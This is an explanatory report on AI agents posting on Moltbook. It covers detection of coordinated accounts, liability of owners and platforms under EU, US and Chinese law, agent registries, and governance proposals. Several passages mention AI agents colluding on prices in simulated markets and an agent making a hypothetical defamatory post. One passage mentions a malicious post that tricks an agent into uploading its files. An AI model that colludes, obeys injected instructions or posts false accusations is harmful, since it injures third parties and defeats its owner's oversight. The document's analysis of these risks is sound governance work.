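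Repeated meetings are a better sign, but they also have to be compared with the number expected by chance. Two agents called Subtext and cybercentry commented on 211 of the same posts. They made 2,204 and 1,671 comments in total. If about 40% of posts drew any comments, as in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the two had roughly 23,000 posts to meet on. If each agent had chosen posts at random from these and commented only once on each, they would have met on about 159. Comments cluster on popular posts, which raises the expected number further, so the 211 meetings may reflect only how active the agents were and how popular the posts were.

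False alarms matter most when real offenders are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 2,000 of 100,000 accounts are coordinated, it flags 1,800 of them and 4,900 innocent ones. If the platform suspended every flagged account, nearly three out of four suspended agents would have done nothing wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review the evidence when an episode is detected, rather than treating the detection as proof of intent. Moltbook's staff could check records that outside researchers can't see, such as which accounts connect from the same internet address or registered within the same minute. Those records could help distinguish one operator's fleet from agents that merely run the same model.

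## Who answers for what agents post?

Suppose the email-sorting agent falsely claims on Moltbook that a neighborhood bakery has poisoned its customers, and the bakery loses business. Moltbook can take the post down, but the bakery also wants compensation. An agent owns nothing and cannot appear in court, so the bakery has to seek compensation from the people and companies connected to the agent, chiefly its owner and Moltbook.

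### Moltbook's terms before and after Meta

Moltbook's first terms of service reportedly made agents responsible for the content they posted. Clawslist, a marketplace for AI agents, has a similar rule. Its *Terms of Service* make agents responsible for the accuracy of their listings, and owners responsible for monitoring and managing what their agents do there. Making agents responsible does little to help the bakery, because nobody can collect damages from a program. At most, the bakery could argue that the owner supervised the agent carelessly.

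Moltbook changed its terms within a week of Meta's announcement in March 2026 that it was buying the site. Under the new terms, agents have no "legal eligibility" and owners are "solely responsible" for their agents and "any actions or omissions", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Amid AI Agent Boom, the Tech Industry Makes It Clear*. AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, which summarizes a report by The Verge, says owners are responsible whether or not the agent acts autonomously and regardless of what they intended. Digital Today reports that Moltbook also set a minimum age of 13 and stopped vouching for the reliability of AI-generated content.

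A contract binds only people who accept it, so it matters how existing owners agreed. The blog post *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026) quotes an X user who said that Meta had canceled every agent's API key, and that owners had to accept the new terms and pass a human check to get a new one. One X post is thin evidence, but if it is right, every agent that posted after the change had an owner who had agreed to answer for it.

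An owner may be bound by terms that only the agent has seen. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets programs form a contract that no person has reviewed. The parties to the contract are the people or companies using the programs. Moltbook therefore changed little by denying agents "legal eligibility", since agents already could not be parties themselves.

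The word "solely" also overstates what a contract can do. The bakery never agreed to Moltbook's terms, so they cannot stop it from suing Meta if the law allows such a claim. The clause mainly helps Meta in a dispute with the owner. It is weakest against owners who are minors, because they can cancel most contracts in most US states.

X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) also made users responsible, from 9 October, for their use of "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

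### What the registry can prove

Meta's Vishal Shah gave the link between agents and their owners as a reason for buying Moltbook. In a post quoted in The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*, he wrote that its system "establishes a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, suspects Meta is interested in advertising. In SiliconANGLE's *Meta Platforms buys Moltbook, the bizarre and fascinating social network* (2026), he said that agents will need some way to learn which products are still available, and that Moltbook's technology might provide one.

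The registry is like a license plate register, which links a car to its keeper but doesn't identify the driver. When an owner claims an agent by posting on X, the post shows that whoever controlled that X account at the time confirmed the claim. The registry doesn't include much of what the bakery would want to know.

| Question | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| Which account published the post? | The account whose key came with the request, though someone may have copied the key |
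| Who set up the agent? | Only which X account confirmed the claim |
| Who controls the agent now? | Nothing, if the agent or the X account has changed hands |
| Did the owner ask for the post? | Nothing |
| Did a language model write it? | Nothing |

The leaked keys and O'Reilly's verified Grok account showed that the first two answers in the table can mislead.

The registry's coverage is also limited. Humans had verified only about 7% of registered agents by June 2026. Those verified agents still outnumber all the agents that had posted or commented by October, so the registry may cover most of the active ones, but the totals don't show how many agents are in both groups.

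Protocols for agents outside Moltbook have the same problem. A2A, a standard that lets agents hand tasks to one another, now includes signed "agent cards". *AI代理2026社交網絡* (張, 2026) points out that a card can verify who issued an agent but not on whose behalf it is currently acting. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes to close this gap with a credential in which the owner names the agent and limits what it may do. In the bakery case, such a credential could show that the owner had authorized the agent to post on Moltbook, but not who thought of the poisoning story.

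### How other platforms admit, label and remove

Reddit, unlike Moltbook, is meant for people to post on, and it tolerates only bots that follow its rules. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out the policy on 25 March 2026, and PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes it in detail.

| | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Agents whose owners confirm them | People, and bots whose developers register them |
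| Identity | The owner's X account | No general check, but suspicious accounts may have to show that a human is behind them |
| Labels | Whether the author solved the puzzle | "[App]" on permitted bots |
| Removal | Suspension after ten failed puzzles | About 100,000 bot accounts a day |

Reddit's human check can be as simple as a passkey, a login that requires a physical action such as touching a phone. This makes it likely that a person was present, but one person could pass the check for many accounts. Reddit is also considering World ID, which scans a person's body to confirm that they are a distinct individual without recording a name. Reddit would ask for government identification only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit may restrict an account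 that fails the check.

None of these checks establishes who wrote the text. Huffman declined to regulate AI-written posts across Reddit, as long as a person holds the account that posts them. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answers can therefore pass as an ordinary Reddit user. People can also pass as agents on Moltbook by posting through the API.

Reddit is also ending public access to its Data API, which bots use to connect to the site. According to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026), Reddit will stop taking new requests for access after 31 October 2026, start removing unregistered apps on 12 January 2027, and end public access in March. Developers can move to Reddit's own platform or negotiate a written agreement. The change will hamper spam, but moderators' helper bots and academic research tools depend on the same access.

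Smaller agent platforms require less. Clawslist requires the web address of a file describing the agent's abilities, and treats registration as the owner's declaration of ownership. The *Terms of Use* for SpaceMolt, a game open to both humans and agents, hold agents to the same standards as human players and make operators responsible for their agents.

A community called pcell.si relies on cryptography and peer review instead. 張 reports that its 135 active agents had made 3,157 statements, checked one another's statements 7,502 times and concluded 15 two-party contracts. Each statement was checked about 2.4 times on average, far more than most Moltbook posts are. The totals do not measure how often a check caught an error. A signing key also identifies only the agent, not its owner.

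Appeal is the least developed part of these systems. SpaceMolt can suspend a player immediately and without notice for anything its operators consider "otherwise objectionable". On Reddit, one user who feared the new checks recalled that Instagram had mistaken her for a bot and she had lost her account. She sent in videos of herself but could not find a human to review the case. Others worried that hostile users would report accounts with unpopular views. That fear is reasonable, because false reports quickly removed well-behaved agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations.

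### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content its users store there, as long as the service does not know of the content or removes it promptly after learning of it. The bakery should therefore send Moltbook a notice that identifies the post and explains why it is unlawful. If Moltbook then leaves the post up, it risks becoming liable itself.

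The Act defines a user as a natural or legal person, so the user here is the owner, not the agent. However, a host loses its protection if the user acts under the host's "authority or control". The bakery could argue that Moltbook exercises control because, through its heartbeat.md file, it tells agents to visit and encourages them to write. Moltbook could answer that owners choose to install the file and can delete it, and that nothing in it suggested accusing a bakery. Moltbook has the stronger argument for ordinary agents, but its position would be much weaker if the post came from Clawd Clawderberg, the platform's own administrator.

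The same Act gives owners a right of appeal. A platform must explain a removal or suspension and accept complaints about it for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on those complaints, which may not be fully automated, so an AI administrator could not handle appeals by itself. Small companies are exempt from the complaint rules, but Meta will find it hard to claim that exemption for a site it owns.

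The EU's AI Act adds duties of transparency in Article 50. Three of them bear on agents' posts:

- Providers of systems that talk to people must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate text must mark the output so that a machine can recognize it as artificial.
- Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

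The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to meet the marking duty, so the deadline for those generators depends on the amended text.

The third duty excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so it does not cover a hobbyist's agent but may cover a company's agent that posts about food safety. The article also does not help against people who pose as agents, since it only requires AI to be recognizable as AI.

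New EU rules on defective products apply to software that comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. They will not help the bakery much, because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a ruined reputation. They also exempt free software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could protect volunteers who contribute to OpenClaw.

### The United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms more than European law does. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information somebody else provided, even if the site knows about the post and leaves it up. The bakery's notice would therefore not have the effect it has in Europe. The immunity does not cover copyright claims or federal criminal law.

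The immunity also doesn't cover content that the site itself helps to create. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that the housing site Roommates.com could be liable for discriminatory questions that it required users to answer, because it had contributed materially to what made the listings unlawful. Moltbook's instruction files encourage posting in general, which falls far short of that kind of contribution. If an edited file told agents to warn people about bakeries, Moltbook's role would be much closer to that of Roommates.com.

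Section 230 gives an agent's owner a weak defense. The statute protects users as well as websites, but only for information that someone else provided. The owner might argue that the model, or the company behind it, provided the words. But anyone responsible for creating content even "in part" counts as its provider, and an owner who configured the agent and let it post on the site will struggle to deny any part in what it wrote.

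AMLEGALS's *A social network for AI agents*, a law firm's note, says that the owner is the principal and that "the bot did it" is no defense. That conclusion is mostly right, but for a different legal reason. In American common law a principal acts through another person, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The distinction matters because an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without being at fault, whereas the user of a tool is usually liable only for their own wrong, such as using it carelessly. A private person or business that sues for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence. The bakery would have a strong case against an owner who ignored earlier false accusations by the same agent, and a weaker one against an owner whose agent had never made any.

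Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the harm was foreseeable. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada had suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its site.

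Companies face a further risk because their agents hold confidential files. Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (2026), a briefing for corporate lawyers, lists confidentiality, intellectual property, regulation and cybersecurity among the dangers. AMLEGALS gives the example of a malicious post that tricks an agent into uploading all its PDFs. The company is then a victim, but it may also have broken its duty to keep personal data reasonably secure.

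### China

In June 2026, China approved seven national standards on connecting AI agents. According to 張, they cover identity codes for agents and how agents find one another across systems, interact and use tools. (張's article wrongly dates Moltbook's launch to the same month.) The standards are meant to let agents from different makers work together and trust one another's identities. A common identity code would help the bakery trace an agent, but it would not settle who has to pay.

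China's general law covers liability for what agents post. Under the Civil Code, a user who harms someone online is liable, and a platform that fails to act on a notice shares liability for the further harm. Separate rules in force since September 2025 require visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content and require platforms to check for the hidden ones. This places more of the labeling work on platforms than EU law does.

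### Many owners, no author

The bakery's case becomes harder if 40 agents took part. Suppose one agent asks whether the bakery's bread is safe, a second mentions a customer who fell ill, a third supplies a date, and the rest repeat the story and add details. None of the agents' owners asked for these posts, and no single post contains the whole accusation.

Each owner can be liable for what their own agent added. In the United States, an owner whose agent only copied another agent's text may be immune, because Section 230 protects users who pass on other people's words. But agents rarely copy exactly, and a paraphrase that adds a false detail is new content. An agent that only asked a question may not have defamed anyone, even if its question started the chain of posts.

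To make one owner pay for all the damage, the bakery would normally have to show that the owners acted together, which strangers whose programs merely read the same thread did not do. If one person runs all 40 accounts, however, that person is responsible for every post. The registry would be most useful in that case, unless the operator had used a separate X account for each one.

Competition law dealt with a comparable situation in the 2016 *Eturas* case, in which the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system sent its travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that a travel agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the scheme unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. Proof that the message had arrived did not by itself establish that the agency knew of it. If a seller's AI agent receives a proposal to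 fix prices, a court will have to decide whether the agent's knowledge counts as the seller's. If pricing agents never exchange messages, there may be no agreement to punish, since US law allows sellers to watch and follow one another's prices.

*Moltbook and the AI Alignment Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends human liability as a practical answer for now, because courts can apply rules they have developed for people over centuries. It argues that this is unlikely to keep working as AI becomes more capable. Owners would already struggle to check everything their agents post, and having to do so would leave them little benefit from having an agent. At Moltbook's limits of 48 posts and 100 comments a day, an owner who spent 30 seconds checking each text would need 74 minutes a day for one agent and more than 12 hours for ten.

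### Proposals for governing groups of agents

Rules aimed at single owners may miss harm that arises between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail: agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may harm each other (conflict), and agents may collude. Measures against collusion can make miscoordination worse. In the shared-storage experiment, for instance, separating the agents' storage prevented unplanned contact but also left both partners unable to solve their problem.

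**Agent identifiers** are the basis for most other proposals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) lists identifiers, and ways of binding an agent to a person or company, among the systems that agents will need. If the bakery's accuser carried an identifier, a court could order the issuer to name the owner. The main drawback is the loss of privacy. An agent that sorts email, books doctors' appointments and posts about politics would leave the same identifier everywhere, and anyone who collected those records could reconstruct much of its owner's life. Using a different pseudonym on each site would reduce this risk, but it would also hide an operator who runs the same scheme on several sites. The size of both effects depends largely on who can link the pseudonyms and whether they need a court order to do so.

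**Limits on transactions** cap how much an agent can spend or how often it can trade. Some of the technology exists. 張 describes a Mastercard system that records which permissions a person has given an agent, and a draft internet standard that would hold a payment until the other agent has delivered verified work. But one owner can run many agents. A cap of $10 a day per agent allows an owner with 50 agents to spend $500, so the cap has to apply to the owner, which raises the privacy problem again. A cap also affects some honest users more than others. 張 gives a range of half a cent to 15 cents per payment, so $10 covers anywhere from 66 to 2,000 transactions. An agent that legitimately looks up thousands of prices would reach the limit long before a swindler who needs one large payment.

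**Circuit breakers** stop activity when it becomes abnormal. US stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) recommends similar mechanisms for markets of AI agents. Moltbook could pause posting when nearly identical posts suddenly multiply, as they did in the token flood of 9 February. But while a stock index directly measures the falling prices that exchanges worry about, a surge of posts may be spam or a useful warning about a malicious skill. Anyone who can produce enough posts could also trigger the breaker deliberately and silence the whole site. Pausing only the format or submolt concerned would limit the damage in both cases.

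**Enforced rules** would penalize a group's conduct while it happens. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this in simulated markets where agents chose how much to sell. Published rules with automatic penalties cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%, while a written ban in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference. The experimenters could see every sale, which made violations easy to detect. A platform sees only activity on its own site, and a rule strict enough to catch hidden deals there would also penalize sellers who independently respond in the same way to the same change in costs.

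**Incident reporting** would let platforms and developers learn from failures elsewhere, as airlines do. Chan and colleagues include it in their plan, and it would be especially useful for schemes that span several sites. The AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents, but only from providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models. An ordinary owner on Moltbook is neither, and may have nothing to report. Each of the 40 owners in the bakery's case would find one harmless-looking comment in their agent's log, so only the platform could see that the comments formed a campaign. Moltbook could compare the logs if owners handed them over, but an OpenClaw agent's log may contain its owner's email and private files. A report limited to the time, the account and the public text would protect that data but omit the instructions that show whether an owner had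 planned the post.
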